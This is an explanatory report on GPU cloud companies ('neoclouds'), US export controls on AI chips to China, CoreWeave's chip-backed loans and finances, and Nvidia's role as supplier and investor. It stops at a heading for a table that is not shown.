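# GPU cloud companies and the US–China competition over AI computing power

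## What GPU clouds are and how US chip controls work

A GPU cloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips and the systems around them. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors first built to draw video-game images that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. The American company Nvidia designs most of the GPUs in use. The industry calls these cloud companies "neoclouds", and the best known are CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda, Crusoe and Nscale. They buy chips by the tens of thousands, largely with borrowed money, and rent them to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to trading firms, and to larger cloud companies that don't have enough of their own.

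Governments also compete over computing power for AI, or "compute". Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China, arguing that they help China design weapons, plan military operations and monitor its citizens. It does this through export controls, which mostly govern the movement of goods and technical knowledge. Much of the recent debate about these controls stems from the fact that companies that rent out chips don't send their customers any goods.

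### What a customer rents

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working on one job. Each chip does a share of the calculation and repeatedly exchanges results with the others, so a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. Customers therefore rent a whole system, called a cluster. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, usually comes eight to a server, with fast links between the eight. The GPU cloud connects the servers through a high-speed network, adds storage for the training data and saved copies of the model, and houses everything in a building with enough electricity and cooling. The industry measures clusters by the number of chips or by the power they draw, in megawatts. The largest contracts cover roughly 100,000 chips, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, a newsletter analysis of six GPU cloud companies.

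According to Burch and Margulies (2026) in *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won’t Survive The AI Boom*, an analysis for the investment firm Contrary, the most popular form of GPU cloud is now "bare metal", meaning machines with no extra software installed. They explain that buyers prefer to run their own software and see little reason to pay extra for the provider's. This makes it harder for providers to keep customers, since a customer who rents only hardware can easily switch to a competitor.

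The length of the rental matters more than the software. A customer with a short job can rent by the hour. Burch and Margulies put the going rate for an H100 at about $2 an hour in June 2026, so an eight-chip server costs about $384 a day. A customer with a large model to train reserves a cluster for one or more years. For one-year terms, Measured AI cites an index by the research firm SemiAnalysis that rose from about $1.95 per H100-hour in May 2025 to $2.65 in May 2026. At $2.65, ten thousand H100s cost about $232 million for a year. The two mid-2026 prices can differ because cluster size, networking and the length of the commitment all affect the price, and there is no standard unit of rented compute.

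Long reservations are usually take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. Burch and Margulies find that few buyers will sign for more than twelve months, because they fear being stuck with outdated chips, while Measured AI describes AI labs that want thousands of connected chips "reserved for years, delivered on a date". The two sources are probably describing different customers. A start-up that needs a few servers can delay committing, but a leading lab can't plan its next model without knowing that the cluster will be there. Lenders are also willing to finance the chips once such a lab has signed a long contract, as CoreWeave's history shows.

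### Hyperscalers, landlords and marketplaces

A hyperscaler is one of the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Like a GPU cloud, it rents out AI chips, but it also offers databases, office software, ordinary servers and many other products, and it can pay for much of its construction from its own profits. Hyperscalers still dominate the market. Companies worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in the trade publication CRN (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Amazon took 26% of that spending, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, while CoreWeave, the largest GPU cloud, took 2%.

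GPU clouds first won customers on price and speed. In Northern Virginia in early 2025, an hour on an eight-chip Nvidia DGX H100 server, rented on demand, cost an average of $98 from the three big hyperscalers and $34 from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Evolution of the Neocloud*. That is $12.25 per chip against $4.25. The hyperscalers get larger discounts from hardware suppliers, but they also carry the overhead of a huge product range and expect higher profit margins. The comparison is nearly two years old and covers only on-demand prices, so it is a poor guide to what a large customer would pay now. Data Center Frontier's other point is less dated: the GPU cloud's cost advantage depends on keeping its chips busy and narrows quickly when they stand idle.

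GPU clouds often rent their sites from a landlord that owns the land, the building and the grid connection but no AI chips. For example, Ionic Digital, which came out of the bankruptcy of a cryptocurrency company, owns a site in Ward County, Texas. Nscale, a GPU cloud, signed a lease of ten and a half years for the site in October 2025 and announced that it would install about 104,000 Nvidia chips there. Microsoft is the customer for the computing power. Measured AI, which describes the deal, calls it "the structural fact of the business model" that GPU clouds sign leases of ten to fifteen years but fill the buildings with chips that command premium prices for only two to five.

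A marketplace matches people who have spare chips with people who want to rent them, without necessarily owning any itself. Attwood (2025), in *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers*, distinguishes Vast.ai, a marketplace, from true GPU clouds on this basis. Attwood also excludes Vultr, which rents out GPUs but sells traditional cloud services as well.

Analysts disagree about which companies count as GPU clouds. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) lists Core Scientific among the leading ones. Measured AI treats it as a landlord that leases five sites to CoreWeave. Adding the two companies' revenues risks counting some money twice, because part of what CoreWeave's customers pay goes to Core Scientific as rent.

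### Cryptocurrency, graphics and the shortage of 2023

Several of these companies started in cryptocurrency mining, in which computers run calculations in competition for newly issued coins. Miners of ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used GPUs. CoreWeave began by mining ether in 2017, then looked for other uses for its chips, such as rendering images for film and animation studios. Ether mining ended in September 2022, when the Ethereum network changed its design, and miners needed other uses for their GPUs.

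Bitcoin miners could not reuse their chips, because bitcoin mining runs on specialised processors that are useless for AI. But they had sites with substations and large grid connections, and staff who knew how to run hot machines around the clock. Crusoe started in 2018 by burning waste gas from oil wells to power small data centres, and did not sell its bitcoin business until June 2025. Nscale grew out of the data centre arm of Arkon Energy, a bitcoin miner. Other miners rent out their sites rather than run GPU clouds themselves. Lambda and Nebius have different histories. Lambda, which Stephen and Michael Balaban founded in 2012, spent a decade selling GPU machines and cloud time to researchers. Nebius is what remained of the Russian internet company Yandex after it sold its Russian businesses in 2024.

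Their opening came in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months every large technology company wanted H100s. Nvidia couldn't supply them fast enough, largely because its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, had too little capacity for the advanced packaging that joins each processor to its memory. Hyperscalers had waiting lists, so a small company with chips on order and a building with power could rent out everything it installed to customers who would normally have gone to Amazon.

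The shortage of chips has since eased. Burch and Margulies report that in June 2026 a buyer could get new Nvidia B300 servers in 8 to 16 weeks, whereas lead times in 2025 had exceeded six months. Data centre space with power is now harder to find than chips. Almost every shared data centre in the United States and Canada is full, and utilities quote four to seven years for a new grid connection. Hyperscalers look for campuses of 100 megawatts or more, which leaves sites with less power to other companies. Burch and Margulies expect this opportunity to last three to five years, until the big new sites start operating.

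### The size of the sector in 2026

Measured AI estimates that GPU clouds took in about $12 billion a quarter in mid-2026, an annual rate of $48 billion. That is plausible given Synergy's figures of $9 billion for the last quarter of 2025, more than three times the figure a year earlier, and over $25 billion for 2025 as a whole. ABI Research's *Number of Neocloud-Operated Data Centers* (2026) counts 696 facilities in 2026.

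Forecasts differ much more. Measured AI expects $300 billion a year by 2030, and Synergy expects close to $400 billion by 2031. Gartner (2026) expects GPU clouds to hold 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market in 2030, which is about $53 billion, hardly more than Measured AI's rate for mid-2026. Gartner is presumably counting a narrower kind of sale, because the sector would otherwise have to stop growing almost immediately. Recent orders suggest continued growth. Gibson (2026), in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure*, reports that in 2026 Anthropic alone committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda. But Gibson also quotes Martina Raveni, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, who warns that such commitments are not cash. The GPU clouds must first spend tens of billions of dollars, mostly borrowed, to build what they have sold.

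### How a US export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips. Its regulations list controlled goods, software and technical knowledge by code number. Most trade needs no licence. Whether a transaction needs one depends on the item, the destination country, the organisation receiving it and what that organisation will do with it. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot be sent controlled goods without a licence. It announces in advance how it will treat each kind of licence application. Applicants can expect approval if their case falls under a "presumption of approval" and refusal if it falls under a "presumption of denial".

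Exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country can all require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines an export as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", such as a dealer in California sending a server to a company in Singapore. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the Singapore company sends the server on to Malaysia, US law still applies even though no American takes part. A transfer is a change in an item's end user or end use within the same foreign country, such as the Malaysian owner selling the server to another firm in the same city. Exporters can't avoid a licence requirement by routing a shipment through a third country, because BIS treats goods in transit as exports to their final destination.

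An export can also occur without a shipment. A "deemed export" occurs when someone reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, for instance by letting that person read a chip's design files. The concept doesn't cover the use of a finished machine.

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, but the US can still control them through its foreign direct product rules. These rules cover an item made abroad if it is the product of certain US technology or software, or of a factory that depends on equipment derived from such technology or software, as every advanced chip factory does.

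### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first applied this system to AI chips as a class on October 7, 2022. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), created one new category for high-performance chips and another for computers that contain them. The rule required a licence to export, reexport or transfer these items to or within China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. A separate control covered parts for supercomputers in or bound for China. BIS gave mainly military reasons, naming nuclear weapons design, missile simulation and battlefield planning, but also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

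The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it met two thresholds, one for calculating power and one for the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower links but about the same calculating power for AI work, and legally sold them in China. In October 2023, BIS dropped the threshold for link speed and based the control on one measure, total processing performance (TPP).

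TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H100's TPP is therefore about 15,800. Because the formula multiplies speed by bit length, a designer gains nothing by quoting the speed for a different number format. The H100 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, at about 989 trillion operations a second, and 989 × 16 gives practically the same result. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips many of the zeros, but the rule doesn't count that rate.

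The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100 has more than three times that. The H800 also came under the controls once link speed was no longer a criterion. BIS added a second test, performance density, to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many small chips. Performance density is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, and the test covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The H100, at 814 square millimetres, has a density of about 19.

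The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also changed who needed a licence. The 2022 rule's basic requirement depended on whether chips were going to China, so it did not stop a Chinese company from ordering them for a subsidiary elsewhere. The new rule required a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. BIS would presume denial for those recipients. The rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries, partly to catch chips that might be sent on to China, but BIS would normally presume approval there for buyers without a Chinese parent. The changes took effect on November 17, 2023.

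Companies complained about the complexity of the 2022 rule. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that others would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the chip thresholds. Other commenters wanted more notice before such rules took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

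### Chips that stay where they are

Suppose a Chinese AI company wants to rent a cluster of H100s from a Japanese-owned GPU cloud in Osaka. Shipping the chips to Japan required no licence, because Japan is a close US ally and the recipient is Japanese. The Chinese company sends its data and code over the internet, trains its model on the cluster, and downloads the finished model. Using chips in a distant data centre without owning or holding them is called remote access, which BIS addressed in a November 2026 rule.

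It is hard to identify anything the 2022 and 2023 rules control when the Chinese company uses the chips in Osaka remotely. No chip crosses a border, so there is no reexport. A transfer within Japan is a closer match because it requires a change of end user. But the regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, and the Chinese company uses the chips without receiving them. Nobody shows the company a design file, so the deemed export concept doesn't apply. The supercomputer control depends on the machine's location, so it doesn't cover one in Osaka. The 2023 headquarters test applies to the company that takes delivery, which the Chinese company doesn't do.

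Some limits applied to services. US persons could not knowingly support a foreign nuclear or missile programme in any form. But a Chinese company training a commercial language model could rent H100s by the hour from a foreign owner, even though an application for a licence to sell it the same chips would face a presumption of denial from BIS.

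## CoreWeave: turning customer contracts into chips and debt

A GPU cloud has to pay for its chips years before it earns back their price in rent. When the H100 shortage began in 2023, CoreWeave had customers but very little money, so it borrowed against its customer contracts and the chips it was about to buy. It has grown this way ever since. Its revenue rose from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024, and it expects $13 billion to $13.3 billion in 2026. It owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026).

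### One loan, from contract to repayment

In early December 2026, CoreWeave arranged its newest loan, which pays for chips that Meta, the owner of Facebook, will use. The financing starts with Meta's promise to pay. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta had committed more than $35 billion to CoreWeave in all, including a $21 billion contract that runs from 2027 to 2032. CoreWeave describes 98% of its revenue as take-or-pay, according to a newsletter analysis of its filed contracts (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Take-or-pay customers must pay for chips they leave idle, but not for capacity that CoreWeave has yet to deliver.

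A CoreWeave subsidiary, CoreWeave Financing DDTL IV-V, LLC, takes out the loan and pledges the chips, Meta's contract and the agreement for a site in Dalton, Georgia, as security. Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (2026) describes the loan as non-recourse. If Meta's payments fall short, the lenders can seize what the subsidiary has pledged, but they can't demand the missing money from the parent company. In return, they have first claim on those assets, ahead of the parent's creditors.

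"DDTL" stands for delayed-draw term loan. Lenders agree to a maximum in advance, and the borrower draws the money in stages as chips arrive, so it doesn't pay full interest on money for chips it doesn't have yet. For the December loan, the lenders instead pay the whole $4.35 billion at the start, and part of it goes into an escrow account. The six-year loan costs three percentage points more than SOFR, a benchmark based on overnight loans secured by US government bonds. In November CoreWeave had told analysts to expect a total of 7% to 7.5%. Investors placed orders for more than $8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026).

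In these deals, the parent buys the servers and sells them to the subsidiary, which pays with the borrowed money. The loan rarely covers the full cost, so the parent has to fund the rest. CoreWeave said this one would finance more than 90% of the spending, but a loan it signed in August 2026 finances only 70%.

Once Meta can use the servers, its payments go into an account set up for the deal. The lenders take their interest and principal first, and the parent gets what remains. Most of the newer loans also contain a "cash trap", which stops payments from the account to the parent if CoreWeave breaches the customer's contract badly enough for the customer to end it. In the March 2026 loan on which CoreWeave modelled this one, the parent's bankruptcy also stops these payments.

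Lenders accept about 7% because they are relying mainly on Meta. In November Meta sold five-year notes that pay 5.85%. CoreWeave's own notes due in 2031, which have no chips or contracts behind them, yielded 17.9% on November 25. *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) points out a drawback for shareholders, who may be the last to be paid.

### From 15% interest to Meta's credit

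CoreWeave signed its first large loan of this kind in the summer of 2023, borrowing $2.3 billion from a group led by the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar Capital. The interest rate was 9.62 percentage points over SOFR, or about 15% in total at the time. Lenders had little idea what a repossessed H100 would sell for, and CoreWeave had almost no track record.

The second loan, for about $7.6 billion in May 2024, had terms that depended on the customer's credit rating. The lenders financed 90% of the equipment for contracts with investment-grade customers, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. For contracts with other customers, they financed 60% and charged 13 percentage points over SOFR, according to a comparison of the loan agreements in Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (2026).

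CoreWeave listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in March 2025. It had hoped for $47 to $55 a share but settled for $40, and raised $1.4 billion after costs by selling 37 million shares. By comparison, CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, shows that it spent $7.7 billion in cash on property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026 alone. But the listing also made it easier to raise money from a wide range of investors. Besides ordinary bonds, CoreWeave has since sold several billion dollars of convertible notes, which holders can exchange for shares.

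Meanwhile, the chip-backed loans became cheaper. In July 2025 CoreWeave announced a $2.6 billion loan at four percentage points over SOFR to buy equipment for OpenAI. In March 2026 it signed one for $8.5 billion, reportedly backed by contracts with Meta, and Moody's rated the loan A3. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal, calls it the first investment-grade financing secured by GPUs. The table below lists six of the eight loans, with balances from Cape Fear Advisors.

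| Loan | Maximum size | Points over SOFR | Owed on September 30, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDTL 1.0, 2023 | $2.3 billion | 9.62 | $1.1 billion |
| DDTL 2.0, May 2024 | $7.6 billion | up to 13.00 | $2.8 billion |
| DDTL 3.0, July 2025 | $2.6 billion | 4.00 | $2.3 billion |
| DDTL 4.0, March 2026 | $8.5 billion | 2.25 | $4.6 billion |
| DDTL 5.0, May 2026 | $3.1 billion | 4.50 | $2.7 billion |
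| DDTL 4.5, December 2026 | $4.35 billion | 3.00 | not yet signed |

The other two are DDTL 2.1, with $2.5 billion outstanding, and DDTL 5.5, the August 2026 loan, with $1.6 billion.

The rate depends heavily on who the customer is. According to CoreWeave, the May 2026 loan pays for equipment for two large customers without an investment-grade rating. Its margin is twice that of the Meta-backed loan signed two months earlier, which adds $22.5 million a year in interest for every billion dollars borrowed. But Meta's contracts supported both the March and the December loans, and the December lenders still asked for 0.75 points more, presumably because they had become warier of GPU clouds, or of CoreWeave in particular.

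### The third quarter of 2026

CoreWeave published its third-quarter results on November 10. Revenue was $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier. Net interest expense was $846 million, or 23% of revenue, and the net loss was $709 million. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reported these figures from the company's release. The second-quarter figures below are from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s Backlog Reaches About $104 Billion as Interest Expense Hits $640 Million* (2026).

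| Quarter | Revenue | Net interest | Interest as share of revenue | Net loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third, 2025 | $1,365 million | $310 million | 23% | $110 million |
| First, 2026 | $2,078 million | $536 million | 26% | $740 million |
| Second, 2026 | $2,575 million | $640 million | 25% | $626 million |
| Third, 2026 | $3,661 million | $846 million | 23% | $709 million |

CoreWeave made an operating profit, before interest and tax, of $207 million in the latest quarter, after an operating loss of $144 million in the first quarter. Interest in the latest quarter was four times the operating profit. The company expects to pay another $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in interest in the fourth quarter. Its full-year forecast implies fourth-quarter revenue of $4.7 billion to $5 billion, so interest would still take up between a fifth and a quarter of revenue.

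Part of the loss comes from growth. At the end of September, CoreWeave had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power but was using only about 1.7. It borrows for chips and signs leases on buildings before customers start paying, and a company doubling in size always has a lot of unfinished capacity. It plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, almost three times its expected revenue. The combined accounts don't show how profitable a finished cluster is.

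CoreWeave's backlog, the contracted revenue it has yet to earn, reached about $132.5 billion, up from $104 billion in June. At the third-quarter rate, CoreWeave would take about nine years to earn the full amount. The backlog includes some of its own estimates of future revenue, and it can collect the money only if it delivers the capacity.

### Prepayments, and an end to unsecured borrowing

The parent company needs money for its overheads, the interest on its own bonds, and the part of each project that the chip-backed loans don't cover. In the first nine months of 2026, CoreWeave's debt grew by $25.9 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that only $8 billion of this was in the subsidiaries that hold the deals. The parent issued $14.5 billion in new bonds and convertible notes, and most of the rest was credit from equipment suppliers.

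By the autumn, issuing bonds had become very expensive for CoreWeave. Rising interest rates made investors nervous about heavily indebted cloud companies, and CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% of their value in a month, according to *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026). Yields on some of its bonds rose above 16%. On the November 10 call, the finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts that CoreWeave didn't intend to issue more unsecured debt at parent level through 2027 "at current yields", so it could still return to the bond market if yields fall. He also projected that the parent company would take on less than $5 billion of new debt of any kind through 2027.

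CoreWeave hopes to replace much of the bond money with customer prepayments. It told analysts that customers had paid something in advance on 70% of this year's deals, in some cases the full contract value. It expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits in the next three months, compared with the $3.5 billion that prepayments added to its operating cash in the first nine months of the year. Customers that want scarce chips have a reason to agree, and a company like Meta can borrow at 6% to pay a supplier that would otherwise have to borrow at 17%.

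Prepayment can leave CoreWeave with less cash later, though. By the time the cluster opens and CoreWeave records the revenue, it has already received the cash and probably spent it, but it still has to pay for electricity, rent and interest. It may also have to return some of the money. OpenAI's agreement lets it cancel an order and recover unused prepayments if events outside CoreWeave's control delay delivery by 30 days, and Meta's agreement has a similar clause. In the third quarter CoreWeave moved $1.9 billion of prepaid money out of deferred revenue, the account for payments it has yet to earn, because the contracts behind it had become cancellable. It has not reported refunding any customer.

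Shareholders are also supplying some of the missing money. Nvidia bought $2 billion of shares in January, and on December 7 CoreWeave announced a $3 billion share sale to Jane Street, a trading firm that had signed a $6 billion cloud contract with CoreWeave in April. Jane Street is paying $60 a share, above the last trading price of $47.94, but each share comes with a warrant, the right to buy another share at $95 until December 2031. Cape Fear Advisors values the warrant at $18 to $32. By that estimate, Jane Street is paying $28 to $42 for the share itself. CoreWeave won't owe interest on this money, but existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the company.

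### What a chip has to earn

The lowest hourly rent that covers the cost of a chip, including the cost of the money, is

(C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n) + O) / (8,760 × u)

where C is the cost of buying and installing one chip, r the annual cost of capital, n the chip's useful life in years, O the yearly cost of running it, and u the share of hours for which somebody pays. There are 8,760 hours in a year. The first term is the same sum that a bank uses for a mortgage: the fixed yearly payment that returns C with interest over n years.

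The inputs here are illustrative. Take an installed cost of $50,000, capital at 10%, a life of five years, running costs of $6,000 a year and paid use for 90% of hours. The yearly payment is $13,190. Adding the running costs gives $19,190, and dividing by 7,884 paid hours gives $2.43. Changing one input at a time produces these results:

| Change | Break-even price per hour |
| --- | --- |
| None | $2.43 |
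| Life of four years | $2.76 |
| Life of six years | $2.22 |
| Capital at 6% | $2.27 |
| Capital at 17.9% | $2.78 |
| Paid use for 100% of hours | $2.19 |
| Paid use for 70% of hours | $3.13 |

Idle time raises the break-even price more than any other factor in this table, which is why a take-or-pay contract is so valuable. The cost of capital has a smaller effect. Financing a chip entirely at 17.9%, the yield on CoreWeave's 2031 notes, would raise the break-even price by 35 cents.

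An H100 rented for about $2 an hour on a short rental in June 2026 and $2.65 on a one-year term, as noted in the background section. With the basic inputs, an owner of 10,000 chips would make about $17 million a year at $2.65 and lose about $34 million a year at $2. An owner who bought early and signed a multi-year contract during the 2023 shortage probably did better than in either case.

Newer chips cost more but also rent for more. In June 2026 SpaceX, the rocket company, which also owns AI data centres, agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips to Google until June 2029. The deal is worth about $30 billion, according to EconoTimes, or roughly $10.40 per chip-hour if it runs for the full three years. If both the installed cost and the running costs in the example are doubled, the break-even price is $4.87 per chip-hour, less than half the rate in the Google deal.

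CoreWeave quotes prices by power instead of by chip. It charges $20 million to $25 million per megawatt a year on contracts of four or five years, and more than $40 million on shorter ones. If a current chip draws about two kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, a megawatt supports about 500 chips. The long contracts then bring in about $4.60 to $5.70 per chip-hour and the short ones more than $9. At these prices, long contracts earn little more than the doubled break-even, while short ones are much more profitable. Chief executive Michael Intrator said on the November call that short contracts let CoreWeave benefit from strong prices.

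CoreWeave earns most of its current revenue at much lower rates. In the third quarter, its revenue was equivalent to about $9 million a year per megawatt in use. Older contracts probably account for most of the difference, and some of the capacity had only just started running.

### Whether the contracts can repay the debt

One analyst quoted by Dina called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". Critics worry that it depends on a few customers, that its chips will lose value faster than it assumes in its accounts, that data centres open late, and that it will need to refinance its debt at a bad time. CoreWeave replies that payments under its customers' contracts repay each loan within the loan's term. If so, lenders don't have to rely on the resale value of the chips.

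CoreWeave's repayment record so far is favorable. It repaid $1.06 billion on its three oldest loans in the third quarter. Two of them, DDTL 2.0 and 2.1, require faster repayment if the cash that CoreWeave expects from the contracts falls below 1.4 times the remaining interest and principal. CoreWeave reports that it complies with all its loan terms, and it has not disclosed any cash trap or cancelled contract.

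But this reply covers only the chip-backed loans, which made up about $17.6 billion of the $46.9 billion that CoreWeave owed at the end of September. The parent has to pay the rest from cash left over from the deals, new prepayments or new investors. It also guarantees most of the chip-backed loans, apart from DDTL 4.0 and part of DDTL 3.0, so it could still have to repay lenders if a deal failed.

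#### Customers

CoreWeave now depends much less on a single customer. Microsoft provided 62% of its revenue in 2024. During 2025, the largest customer's share of the backlog fell from about 85% to 50% and then to 35%, according to CoreWeave (2025). Meta's commitments of more than $35 billion equal roughly a quarter of the current backlog, although CoreWeave has already earned some of that money.

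Some of the newer customers are riskier than Microsoft. By September 2025 OpenAI had committed about $22.4 billion to CoreWeave, and it needs investors' money to meet obligations of that size. A take-or-pay contract guarantees revenue only if the customer can pay. Lenders have allowed for this risk by charging higher rates and financing a smaller share of the equipment, so the parent company has more of its own money at risk on the weaker contracts.

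#### Ageing chips

CoreWeave's accounts spread the cost of a server over six years. Depreciation and amortisation, the charges for assets wearing out or losing value, were $1.15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 55% of revenue. If the servers lasted only four years, the charge would be up to 50% higher, which could add about $570 million to that quarter's loss of $740 million. CoreWeave would spend no extra cash, because it has already bought the chips, but it would have overstated their value.

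Rental prices so far support the longer estimate of the chips' useful life. The price of a one-year H100 rental rose by about a third between May 2025 and May 2026, when the chip was already several years old. Intrator told investors in November 2025 that a customer had renewed a contract for more than 10,000 H100s at a price within 5% of the original.

These prices reflect a shortage, though, and scarce power may make it worth replacing old chips before they stop working. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and network, so a megawatt supports about 700 of them. At $2.65 an hour, they earn around $16 million a year. For a megawatt of new capacity, CoreWeave gets $20 million to $25 million a year on long contracts and $40 million or more on short ones. Because it would have to buy the new chips, replacing the old ones doesn't make sense yet at the long-contract price,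 though it might at the short-contract price.

#### Late data centres

CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast in November 2025 after a data centre another company was building fell behind schedule. It also lowered its planned capital spending for the year from at least $20 billion to $12–14 billion. The customer agreed to start later and extend the contract, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the deal (Fortune, 2025).

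It helps CoreWeave when a customer agrees to later dates, but the lenders don't necessarily move theirs. In September 2025, CoreWeave accepted a clause that prevents changes to certain customer contracts behind DDTL 2.1 from reducing the scheduled repayments unless those lenders agree. If a customer pays later or pays less, CoreWeave must cover the shortfall from other sources. A longer delay is more dangerous because it can give customers the right to end their contracts and reclaim their prepayments, which CoreWeave may already have spent on chips.

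#### Refinancing

The principal CoreWeave must repay in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11 billion during the third quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43% to 62% of it, or $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion, is not part of the chip-backed loans. The parent company therefore has to find that money at a time when it doesn't want to issue unsecured bonds. The $9 billion of expected prepayments would cover it, but CoreWeave also needs them for construction.

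The August 2026 loan departs from CoreWeave's own principle of matching the length of its contracts to its debt. Contracts behind earlier loans lasted until the debt matured, according to *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), a notice from CoreWeave's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis. The new loan runs for about five years on contracts that average three, a gap that *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) highlights. CoreWeave says it can renew the contracts or rent the chips to someone else, within limits set by the lenders. Moody's rated the loan Ba2, below investment grade.

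How risky the gap is depends on chip rents in 2029. The repayment schedule isn't public, but the earlier example allows a rough estimate. Suppose the loan covers 70% of a $50,000 chip, charges 8% interest and is repaid in equal monthly payments over five years. When the customer leaves after three years, CoreWeave would still owe about 45% of the loan. To make the remaining payments and cover running costs, it would have to rent out the chip for about $1.84 an hour, at 90% paid use. The H100 still rented for about $2 an hour in June 2026, some four years after its release. That is encouraging for CoreWeave, but the margin is only about 16 cents an hour, and by 2029 its chips will be competing with all the computing capacity the industry is now borrowing to build.

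## Nvidia as supplier, investor and customer of GPU clouds

CoreWeave can sign a customer and arrange a loan, but it earns nothing until Nvidia delivers the chips. Nvidia also owns shares in CoreWeave, rents computing power from GPU clouds, and has promised to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. Critics call this circular financing because Nvidia gives money to companies that use it to buy Nvidia chips.

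### Who gets the chips

In August 2026 Nvidia told analysts that its customers' forecasts pointed to demand doubling in the fiscal year ending in January 2028. It expected supply to limit its revenue growth that year to about 70%, and the shortage to last at least until the year ends (*Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026).

The scarcest part limits how many chips Nvidia can sell. Three companies make nearly all of the fast memory in AI chips, and TSMC still does most of the advanced packaging. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, singled out memory, whose price had risen more than the company expected. When an analyst asked chief executive Jensen Huang to rank the shortages, he said the entire supply chain was struggling to keep up.

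In June, buyers could still get B300 servers within a few months, but the B300 belongs to the previous generation, Blackwell. A company that wants a few servers also doesn't face the same queue as one that wants 100,000 chips. Nvidia, meanwhile, has an interest in telling investors that it could sell more than it can make.

Getting a new generation of Nvidia hardware early is especially valuable to a GPU cloud. Nvidia began shipping its latest system, Vera Rubin, in August 2026, and claims that it produces 30 times as much output per megawatt as its predecessor. Even a far smaller gain could let a company with a fixed supply of electricity earn more from the same site while competitors waited. Nvidia named CoreWeave and Nebius among the first companies with Vera Rubin racks running, alongside Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It also chose Nebius as the first customer for a new system built for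 very fast responses.

Nvidia has never published a formula for dividing up its chips. Huang told analysts in February 2024 that the company tries to "allocate fairly" and avoids sending chips to data centres that aren't ready for them. That rule helps any GPU cloud that already has a building with power. Smaller buyers have done well in the shortage. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's data centre sales to hyperscalers grew 13% from the previous quarter, while sales to everyone else grew 25%, though some hyperscalers may have been waiting for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

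Rivals have accused Nvidia of using its allocation of chips to punish disloyal customers. Jonathan Ross, who then ran the chip company Groq, told *The Wall Street Journal* in February 2024 that buyers hid their meetings with Groq because they feared Nvidia would delay their orders. His account is weak evidence, because he was a competitor passing on what customers had told him, and he joined Nvidia in late 2025 as part of a licensing deal. Later in 2024, Bloomberg reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia penalised buyers that also used other companies' chips. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit.

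Some observers suspect that Nvidia favours GPU clouds in which it owns shares. The early deliveries to CoreWeave and Nebius are consistent with this, but both companies also had sites ready and experience running large clusters. Google, Microsoft and Oracle got early racks too, although Nvidia was not a major shareholder in any of them.

### Shares, rentals and guarantees

The table lists Nvidia's main financial ties to GPU clouds, plus its much larger guarantee for OpenAI.

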